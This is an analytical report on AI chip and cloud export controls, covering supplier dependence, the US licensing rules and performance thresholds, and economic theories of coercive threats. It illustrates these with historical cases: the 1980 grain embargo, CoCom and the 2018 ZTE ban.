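# Whether governments can credibly restrict AI chips and cloud access when their own firms are the suppliers

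## AI chips, cloud computing and the ways governments restrict them

Export controls forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad without their government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models, with China as the main target. American firms design most of these chips and own the largest cloud computing businesses, which rent out computing power, so when Washington cuts off a foreign buyer, American firms lose a customer. Whether other governments expect such restrictions to be imposed and to last depends partly on how much the buyer and seller need each other.

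### What an AI chip is and who makes it

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first built to draw the images in video games. Drawing an image and running a neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI, which learns patterns from examples) need the same arithmetic: an enormous number of multiplications and additions that can all run at once. An ordinary server processor has at most a few hundred cores to do them with. Data-centre GPUs of the generation that Nvidia launched in 2022 have more than 14,000, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

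Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the design of these chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its nearest American rival in GPUs is AMD. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-centre GPU that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released each year. They found that the rivals were closing the gap, and had passed Nvidia on some measures, but did not seriously threaten its position. They attribute much of Nvidia's continued dominance to CUDA, its programming software, which other firms' tools have yet to match. A country that switches to a rival chip with similar arithmetic performance will therefore get limited use from it until programmers have moved their code onto it.

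Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea took 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, took 5.4 per cent, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap ones for televisions and power supplies, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the advanced production that AI needs. China's three biggest contract chipmakers together held about 8.5 per cent, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026).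 Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, who made this comparison, argues that China has added mostly older kinds of capacity while demand has grown at the advanced end. Chinese output can still grow while its share falls, because the whole market is growing fast, and SMIC's sales rose 20 per cent in that quarter alone.

An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years at 16-bit precision, while the size and speed of the memory attached to them took more than three years to double. Manufacturers deal with this by placing stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. Three firms supply practically all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 per cent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 and the American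 firm Micron 18, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). China has a stronger position in ordinary memory. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives the Chinese firm CXMT 9 per cent of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory from which HBM is built.

Chip factories depend on a small number of toolmakers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. A chokepoint is a stage of production controlled by a few suppliers that buyers cannot quickly replace. Several of the tightest chokepoints in AI chips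 are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so the United States, which has done the most to restrict the trade, has to persuade its allies to join in or write rules that apply to their firms.

### Renting computing power

A company can rent AI chips by the hour in someone else's data centre instead of buying them. It sends its data and code over a network, runs its program and downloads the result. This is a form of cloud computing. The cloud infrastructure market was worth $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 per cent in a year, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI-specific services made up about a third of the market. Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent.

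Below those three are many smaller providers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives 4 per cent each to Oracle and China's Alibaba Cloud, 3 per cent to SpaceX and its AI business xAI, and 2 per cent each to CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A Chinese customer that loses an American provider can therefore turn to Alibaba Cloud, though Alibaba Cloud needs chips too.

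By a rough estimate from the same Synergy data, Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn more than a quarter of their cloud revenue abroad. The United States accounts for 44 per cent of the world market, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), and the three companies together hold 61 per cent of it. Even if they served every American customer, 17 of their 61 points would have to come from other countries. The true fraction must be higher, since Oracle, CoreWeave and others also have American customers. Most of this foreign revenue comes from countries other than China, many of them allies, so a provider known for cutting off foreign customers would have a lot to lose.

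### Who depends on whom

The table sets out the dependence in both directions. The target in the last column is China unless the entry names another.

| Suppliers | What buyers need from them | What they earn from buyers | What they need from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Data-centre GPUs and the software that runs on them | Nvidia alone: $107.6 billion from data centres in August to October 2026 | Access to the Chinese market; minerals, through their manufacturers |
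| TSMC | Manufacture of advanced chips | $46.7 billion in July to September 2026, 68 per cent of it from high-performance computing | Rare earths and other refined minerals, in materials and machine parts |
| SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory | 50, 33 and 18 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, in EconoTimes | Chinese customers for ordinary memory; for the two Korean firms, their factories in China |
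| ASML and other toolmakers | Machines, spare parts and servicing | Sales of machines, then years of service fees | Chinese chip factories as customers; rare-earth magnets |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Rented chips, storage and software | 61 per cent of a $167.7 billion quarterly market, in TelecomTV | Circuit boards and server parts; in third countries, customers and sites for data centres |

TSMC's figures come from Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, where the high-performance computing category includes more than AI.

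Nvidia seems to depend less on Chinese sales than the size of the Chinese market would suggest. Its forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported. Because Nvidia has already taken those sales out of its plans, a further ban would do it little harm in the short run, although it would still gain from the return of the market and has good reason to lobby for it. Dependence on Chinese minerals is different. The minerals cost little compared with the finished chips, but factories cannot run for long without them, and in 2025 China used its export controls on them as leverage against Washington.

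### The legal tools

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the main agency that writes these rules. Its basic tool is the export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled item to a given place or customer. A licence requirement amounts to a ban only if officials refuse the applications. Under the October 2023 rule (BIS, 2023), officials start from a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and a presumption of approval for most other places that need a licence. The government can therefore loosen or tighten trade by treating applications differently, without changing the list of controlled goods. This flexibility is convenient for negotiators, but it gives buyers less reason to assume that current policy will last.

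To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a performance threshold, the successor to a first version from 2022. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

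Nvidia advertises a speed of 20,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers for its B200 chip, from 2024. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros when at least half of the numbers are zero. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, which doesn't use the shortcut, so the speed it counts is half as high, at 10,000 trillion operations a second, or 5,000 MacTOPS. The score is then 2 × 5,000 × 4 = 40,000.

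Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The B200's TPP is about eight times that. A second test catches smaller chips that a buyer might combine in large numbers. It uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. For chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, the density limit is 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it falls in the strictest category even though its TPP is only half of 4,800. A lower tier covers chips that fall somewhat short of these limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the tests ignore the size and speed of a chip's memory, which matter a great deal for AI, so two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in use.

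Three other tools do not depend on a chip's speed. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and a supplier needs a licence to sell them controlled goods. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. If a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and orders it from TSMC, no American firm takes part in the sale, but BIS can claim jurisdiction because TSMC's factories use American tools and software. End-use controls depend on what the buyer plans to do, and can cover an otherwise unrestricted item if the seller knows that it will go into, say, a Chinese supercomputer or a factory for advanced chips. BIS publishes warning signs for exporters, but these controls still rely on the vigilance of firms that earn money from the sale.

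### Why a chip ban and a cloud cut-off act differently

The target of a ban on chip sales keeps the chips it already owns, and they go on working for years. The ban's effect grows as newer chips appear elsewhere. If Nvidia's best chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, a buyer limited to today's model will be about 2.6 times behind, chip for chip, after two years and more than four times behind after three. It can make up some of the difference by running more old chips and paying for the extra electricity. The early months of a ban therefore show little about whether it works, although it costs the supplier money from the start.

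A customer can lose rented computing the same day the provider closes its account. The customer has no stock of chips to fall back on and may also lose access to data and software stored with the provider. It can move to another provider if one has room. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one firm can split its work among several firms or countries.

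Cloud providers also know more than chip sellers about how their hardware is used. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, observes that export controls rely on checking who is using a chip after it is sold and detecting its diversion through other countries, but provide no way to do either. Cloud providers already record what hardware each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari reports that software trained on signals such as power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though researchers have yet to test it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work.

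Governments can restrict cloud access more quickly than chip supplies, but the legal basis for doing so has been weaker. As Del Sozzo and colleagues note, export controls on chips do not stop users in a restricted country from renting the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, unless those users are themselves under sanctions. An executive order of 2023 told American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

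### Denial and coercion

Governments restrict access to computing for two purposes, denial and coercion. Denial aims to keep a good out of the target's hands whatever the target does. Coercion uses a threatened or actual restriction to change the target's conduct, with relief if it complies. The 2023 chip rule, as stated, is denial, because BIS said it aimed to further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military and named no concession that would end the controls. Offering China better chips in return for looser mineral controls would be coercion, or at least bargaining, even if the chips and the licence form were the same.

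Denial succeeds only while the target goes without the restricted chips or cloud services, so the sender's firms give up those sales for as long as the policy lasts. A coercive threat works best when the target concedes before the sender carries it out. For that, the target must believe both the threat and the assurance that conceding will bring relief. It has no reason to expect relief from a government that insists it will never sell, and it has reason to doubt the threat if the government visibly wants to sell.

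Denial and coercion also call for opposite timing. Denial benefits from surprise. When exporters complained that the October 2022 controls had come too abruptly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts. A coercive threat has to come before the restriction and leave the target time to comply, but the target can use that time to stockpile chips. It cannot stockpile rented computing, but it can use the warning to find another provider.

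## When economic threats are believed: theory and cases before 2018

A restriction can hurt its target badly and still fail. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but the Iraqi army stayed in Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991 and 1992 the United States put much milder pressure on Israel, a friendly country, by withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze the building of new settlements. Economists and political scientists have tried since the 1940s to explain such differences. Much of their answer concerns what each side expects the other to do next, and these expectations are also what make restricting AI chips difficult.

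### Trade as a source of power

Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945, partly to explain how Nazi Germany had gained its hold over south-eastern Europe. He argued that trade strengthens a country in two ways. The supply effect gives it things it needs, such as fuel or machinery for its army. The influence effect gives it power over its trading partners, because they would suffer if it stopped the trade. A partner is most exposed when it gains a great deal from the trade, when finding other markets would be slow and painful, and when powerful people there live off the trade. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more.

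When China buys an Nvidia processor, China gets the supply effect and the United States gets the influence effect. A government that bans the sale to prevent the supply effect also gives up the influence effect, because it cannot threaten to stop a trade it has already stopped.

Hirschman studied trade between pairs of countries, while the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), studied networks, many of which run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut somebody out (the chokepoint effect). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. American officials began collecting data from it after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American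 and European pressure. Cloud computing allows both effects too, because providers keep billing records and can close accounts.

Farrell and Newman explain which governments are in a position to make threats, which is a separate question from whether the threats work. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of Cold War export controls, cites a remark by the political scientist Daniel Drezner that control of a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely but doesn't guarantee their success.

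### Binding oneself

Carrying out an economic threat usually hurts the sender, the government that made it. If the target refuses to give way, the sender may well prefer to drop the matter, and the target knows this. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem with nuclear threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up its freedom to retreat, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. The political scientist Dan Reiter lists several ways states have done this, including signing binding alliance treaties and stationing small numbers of troops where an attack would hit them.

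Schelling also saw that a threat needs a matching promise, a point he developed in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to show that a threat is serious. A leader ties hands by making it more damaging to back down later, typically by taking a public position that voters will punish him for abandoning. A leader sinks costs by spending money now that he will not get back whatever happens, for example to mobilise troops. Only a government that cares about the issue would do either, so both are evidence that the threat is serious. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with these signals, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though it brings a greater risk of war.

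Real measures rarely fall cleanly into one of the two types. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilisation belongs to both, because it costs money whether or not war follows and also improves the odds of winning. Once he allowed for this, bluffing became possible again. The same could happen in the chip trade. A government that buys up rare earths before it announces export controls has spent money and also made Chinese retaliation less painful, which gives it a reason to go through with the controls.

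Some evidence suggests that politicians read signals roughly as the theory supposes. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both kinds of signal affected how much resolve they saw in a leader. However, answering a questionnaire is much easier than judging an adversary in a real crisis.

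### Two inequalities

A simple model can hold most of these ideas. Suppose the target has refused to give way. The sender gains by carrying out its threat if

D + P > C + R

D is the value to the sender of denying the target the goods. P is the harm the sender would suffer, in reputation and at home, if it backed down. C is the losses of the sender's own suppliers, and R is the damage from the target's retaliation.

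Suppose that D = 10, P = 5, C = 12 and R = 8. Carrying out the threat brings the sender 15 and costs it 20, so it would rather back down, and a target that works this out will ignore the threat. Now suppose that other buyers are waiting for the same goods, as they later were for AI chips, and buy the unsold stock. C falls to 2 and the total cost to 10, which makes the threat credible even though the sender has said nothing tougher.

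The target has its own sum to do. If it resists, the sender imposes the restriction with probability q. If it concedes, it pays the cost of conceding, G, and escapes the restriction with probability a. H is the harm that the restriction would do if the target could replace nothing, and s is the share that it can replace, so the actual harm is (1 − s)H. Resisting costs q(1 − s)H on average. Conceding costs G, plus (1 − a)(1 − s)H for the chance that the sender imposes the restriction anyway. Conceding is therefore cheaper when

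(q + a − 1)(1 − s)H > G

The table works through four invented cases, all with H = 100 and G = 20.

| Case | q | a | s | Value of conceding | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely threat, reliable relief | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 28 | Concede |
| Likely threat, unreliable relief | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12 | Resist |
| Certain threat, unreliable relief | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20 | Indifferent |
| Likely threat, reliable relief, better substitutes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 17.5 | Resist |

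In this model, making the promise more reliable helps the sender exactly as much as making the threat more certain. With a 60 per cent replacement rate, adding 0.1 to either q or a adds 4 to the value of conceding. If q and a add up to 1 or less, the target will not concede however great the harm, because it is at least as likely to suffer the restriction after conceding as after holding out.

The two inequalities are connected because q is the target's estimate of whether the first one holds. D makes a threat believable, but it also gives the sender a reason to break its promise not to restrict the goods if the target concedes. Once the target has conceded, the sender no longer has a threat to stand by, so P drops out. The sender will still restrict the goods if D is greater than C + R + B, where B is the cost of breaking its promise.

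With C = 2, R = 8 and P = 5 as before, and no cost to breaking a promise (B = 0), a sender with D = 4 cannot make a believable threat, because D + P = 9 is less than C + R = 10. A sender with D = 14 would impose the restriction whatever the target did. A sender with D = 7 would carry out the threat if the target refused, because D + P = 12 is more than 10, and would keep its word if the target gave in, because 7 is less than 10. So coercion works only when D lies between C + R − P and C + R + B. Schelling's and Fearon's devices raise P, which helps governments that might otherwise back down. A government that might otherwise keep the restriction after the target gives in needs a higher B, perhaps from a treaty or from valuable future dealings that cheating would end.

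A target will therefore doubt a threatened ban if the government's own firms would lose a lot from it, but can be fairly confident that the ban would be lifted as promised, because the firms will lobby for relief. If the firms would lose little, the target will believe the threat but doubt the promise of relief. A government that wants a restriction for its own sake, as Washington said it wanted its chip controls, might make that promise more believable by bargaining over something it minds selling less, such as older chips.

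The model treats each government as a single rational decision-maker, although ministries disagree and the next president may value D differently. It also holds s constant, although a threat gives the target a reason to raise it.

### What targets do with a warning

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger focus on how countries protect themselves against economic coercion. Large scale lowers a dominant supplier's costs, and its product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. These forces make trade profitable, but they also give the dominant country leverage because the alternatives are poor by comparison. Other countries can protect themselves in advance by supporting home producers or limiting their dependence, though they lose some of the gains from trade. Each country may be better off for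 doing so, but when many do it without coordinating, world trade breaks up more than is good for them as a group.

They also argue that a sender's power rises disproportionately as its control approaches the whole of the supply. In a standard formula from trade economics, if suppliers that account for a share w of a buyer's spending on an input cut the buyer off, the input's effective cost is multiplied by 1/(1 − w). This assumes that the alternatives are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2, chosen for illustration). The cost doubles if those suppliers held half of the spending, and rises tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. The target therefore gains most from its first alternatives, even if they are mediocre. Raising the share it supplies itself from 1 to 10 per cent removes most of the damage, although the sender still holds 90 per cent of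 the market.

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) shows how an export ban can create a lasting competitor. One advanced supplier serves two customers, and two weaker firms would like to enter the market. In normal times the leader keeps them out by undercutting them. Then the leader's government bans sales to one customer, which gives that customer a reason to pay for a weaker firm's investment. Once that investment is made, the new supplier stays in the market even after the ban ends. The leader ends up earning less than before the ban, and its customers earn more. The leader's government can prevent this only by getting almost every potential entrant, or the governments behind them, to join the ban.

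Park modelled this on Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea, which he says helped Korean firms obtain materials from suppliers new to the market. The result depends on the weaker firms being good enough for a customer to use at a profit after some investment. That was plausible for chemicals but is far less so for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which no other company makes. Park also assumes that the leader doesn't look for other customers when it loses one, so the model exaggerates the loss to a company with other buyers waiting.

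### How often sanctions work

The best-known figures on how often sanctions succeed come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reports that the 1990 edition, with 116 cases, gave a success rate of 34 per cent overall and 24 per cent for sanctions imposed after 1973. The 2007 edition, with 204 observations, also gave 34 per cent overall. The rate was 51 per cent when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, 31 per cent when it wanted to weaken the target's military power, and 21 per cent when it wanted to stop a military adventure.

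In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 data. He concluded that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of them. In another 8 he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 were trade disputes that he did not regard as sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or less than 5 per cent of the sample. Elliott replied that Pape credited sanctions only where they had worked practically alone, although governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Most of the gap between the 34 and 5 per cent success rates comes from this disagreement over what counts as success.

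Both counts consist almost entirely of imposed sanctions, a weakness that neither definition corrects. Drezner argued that this leaves out most successes. A target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer the sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. If both sides had full information and could agree on any compromise, the sender would either make no threat or get its way without imposing sanctions. Sanctions can still occur because each side may be unsure of the other's resolve or distrust its promises. In Lacy and Niou's model, where neither side knows the other's resolve, governments impose sanctions mainly when they are unlikely to work, because targets have already conceded to the threats that were likely to work.

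Only 5 of the 116 cases in Hufbauer and his colleagues' 1990 data ended at the threat stage, and they rated 4 of those 5 as complete successes. One standard list held five Russian sanctions cases from the 1990s, with a success rate of 40 per cent. Drezner's own search, which included threats, found 39 over the same period, with a success rate of 59 per cent. He then examined American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where the threat stage is easier to observe. A significant number of these disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and they brought larger concessions than the disputes in which it did.

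Pape would not count disputes of this kind, since he thinks states behave differently when their security is at stake. Drezner answers that demands to rewrite domestic law are political too, and that at least six statistical studies had found no sign that the threat of military force made sanctions more successful. His reply is persuasive about the logic of bargaining but less so about the numbers, because few governments would give up a military programme as readily as a tariff. A 59 per cent success rate for Russia, or a high one for American trade threats, is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a threat over AI chips.

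To correct the imbalance, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and their colleagues built a larger dataset called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). Its 2014 version covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a government threatened sanctions, imposed them or both. Studies using it have found that threats often work before sanctions begin, and Bapat and others reported in 2013 that threats of severe costs were far more effective than threats of mild ones. Such datasets still probably miss private threats. Some of these succeeded and others were bluffs that the sender dropped, and Drezner points out that governments have reasons to hide both. Nobody knows how including them would change the measured success rate.

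In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argued that governments that expect to clash again are quicker to threaten each other, but that the target is also less willing to concede. Conceding would weaken the target in the next dispute and give it a reputation for giving in. In the model above, hostility raises D and P for the sender and G for the target. This fits the contrast between Iraq and Israel, and it suggests that the United States will readily threaten China but have difficulty winning concessions.

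### The grain embargo of 1980

On 4 January 1980, less than two weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter cancelled the sale of about 17 million tonnes of American grain to the Soviet Union. He let through the 8 million tonnes a year that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. The United States was the world's largest grain exporter, and the Soviet Union needed livestock feed after a poor harvest. Carter was in a strong position by Hirschman's tests.

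Grain turned out to be easy to replace. Argentina refused to cooperate and sold to the Soviet Union at a premium. Canada, Australia and the European Community had promised not to fill the gap but still filled some of it. The Soviet Union imported about 30 million tonnes in the year to mid-1980, several million fewer than it had planned. In terms of the model, s was high from the start, so the restriction could do only modest harm. G was what the Soviet leadership stood to lose by abandoning a war it had only just begun, so even a perfectly credible threat would probably have failed.

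The federal government took over exporters' cancelled contracts and bought grain to hold up prices, which moved part of the loss from farmers to taxpayers. As Argentine grain went to the Soviet Union, some of Argentina's usual customers bought from the United States instead, so total American grain exports held up well. Farmers nonetheless blamed the embargo for their low prices, and Ronald Reagan campaigned against it. He lifted it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989. Evidently C has to include suppliers' anger as well as their financial losses.

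Reagan's campaign promise also ruined whatever leverage remained, because Soviet leaders who believed him could expect relief without conceding anything. In the model, q falls sharply, and since q and a must sum to more than 1, even a completely reliable assurance could not have made up much of the difference.

The embargo also made another embargo harder. Soviet officials signed long-term supply agreements with Argentina and Canada, much as Park's model would suggest. Congress tied the government's hands in a way that weakened future US threats, passing laws that compensated farmers for selective embargoes and protected farm export contracts already signed.

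### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

American policy on technology sales to the Soviet bloc lasted much longer and had a different purpose, which was to deny the bloc the technology. From 1949 the United States, most of its NATO allies and, later, Japan kept common lists of goods that their firms could not sell there. They drew up the lists in Paris through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which never had a treaty behind it and closed in 1994. The lists covered computers, telecommunications equipment, advanced machine tools and other goods with both civilian and military uses.

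The first inequality should have held easily. CoCom's members were military allies facing a common enemy, which made D large. Trade with the Warsaw Pact countries was at most 10 per cent of the members' total trade, so C was small and those countries had few ways to retaliate. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was short. Its controls then leaked more and more, and the leaks often began with the members.

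Members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s these ran into the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve missile guidance. A French sale of advanced milling machines had larger effects. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for such machines, but changed its mind when it learned French firms were already selling them. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied computer-controlled machines that ended up at a Leningrad shipyard, where they produced quieter propellers for submarines. American analysts discovered this in 1987. A supplier that forgoes a sale loses the revenue without denying the buyer anything if a competitor makes the sale instead. CoCom's members had agreed on D as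 governments, but each firm had its own C.

The list also grew. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended controlling manufacturing know-how more than finished products, which widened the range of civilian technology at issue. When Soviet troops went into Afghanistan in trucks built with Western equipment, members of Congress complained that the list was too short. By the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that people could buy "at a thousand different places", as The Economist put it in 1984. In the model, s for such a computer was close to 1. Keeping it on the list added enforcement work and further irritated the allies, while denying the Soviets very little.

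American presidents also tried to use the controls as a bargaining tool. Carter's advisers wanted to tighten or relax them according to Soviet behaviour, and State Department officials sometimes favoured easing them in return for arms control. Firms complained that they could not plan around such changes, which George Shultz, later Reagan's secretary of state, called "light switch" diplomacy in 1979. The allies objected to using a security arrangement for political ends. They had accepted restrictions because certain goods were said to be dangerous in Soviet hands, and an offer to sell those goods in exchange for good behaviour implied that they were not so dangerous after all. In the model, a high D makes a promise of relief hard to believe, and this difficulty affected CoCom's own members as much as its target.

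The worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union, and in June 1982 he extended them to European firms that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained of layoffs in an already weak economy. The British were especially angry that Reagan expected their firms to take losses while he let American farmers sell wheat to the Soviet Union again. European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions in November. The pipeline went ahead, and the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union.

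Export controls that cover foreign products because they contain American technology can also drive customers away from that technology. Lind and Mastanduno give the example of satellites. American export restrictions encouraged foreign manufacturers to design satellites without American components, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Other competitors were also growing in those years, so the controls may not explain the whole fall.

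It is harder to judge whether CoCom achieved its main purpose. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated from stolen Soviet documents that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from between ten and twelve years in the mid-1970s to between four and six a decade later. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from officials with an interest in the controls. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet technology imports, concluded only that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military development.

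Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of the Soviet technological lag to the Soviet economy. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology, and they obtained a great deal of it. Soviet factories used it poorly because managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by experimenting. Managers at one chemical plant had the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. If managers like these contributed more to the lag than Western controls did, CoCom's record makes export controls look more effective than they were. Chinese firms have been much better at absorbing foreign technology, so Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to work less well.

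A leaky control can still do some good, however, because chip technology moves so quickly that even successful theft leaves the thief behind. The historian Chris Miller notes that Soviet chipmakers copied Western designs, but the originals were obsolete by the time the copies were in production. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures suggest that AI chips improve quickly enough for the same argument to apply. The argument is strongest for a country that only copies. A country that designs its own chips can choose a different route, and the restriction gives it a reason to do so.

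## 2018 to 2022: ZTE, Huawei and the first AI chip controls

Between 2018 and 2020, the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei off from chips, and Japan restricted chemicals that South Korea's chip factories needed. All three restrictions took effect, but their results differed widely. When the United States imposed controls on AI chips in October 2022, Chinese buyers already had several years of evidence about how Washington used export controls.

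### ZTE, 2018

The threat against ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones based in Shenzhen, was unusually explicit. In March 2017 the company admitted 380 violations of American export rules, including supplying networks to Iran and hiding the evidence, and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from receiving goods covered by American export rules, but suspended it as long as ZTE broke no more rules and answered questions truthfully. ZTE then assured BIS that it had disciplined the employees responsible. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent them letters of reprimand and that nearly all of them had received their bonuses. BIS activated the order on 15 April.

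According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE argued that it had no reason to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid cutting some employees' bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken bigger risks before, when it lied to investigators and set up a team to destroy records. In the earlier model's terms, H was enormous and G was trivial, so ZTE should have complied even if it thought the ban unlikely. Perhaps its managers put the probability close to zero, or perhaps the people who paid the bonuses never thought about the ban, and a threat against a company works only if the employees whose conduct has to change take it into account.

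American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's equipment, and a base station does not work without them. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased.

The ban also hurt a few small American suppliers badly. Acacia Communications, which makes optical components, earned 30 per cent of its $385.2 million revenue in 2017 from ZTE, and its shares fell 36 per cent on the day of the announcement, China Daily reported. Oclaro, another optical firm, had earned 18 per cent of its revenue from ZTE (Freifeld, Stecklow and Jiang, 2018, *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens*).

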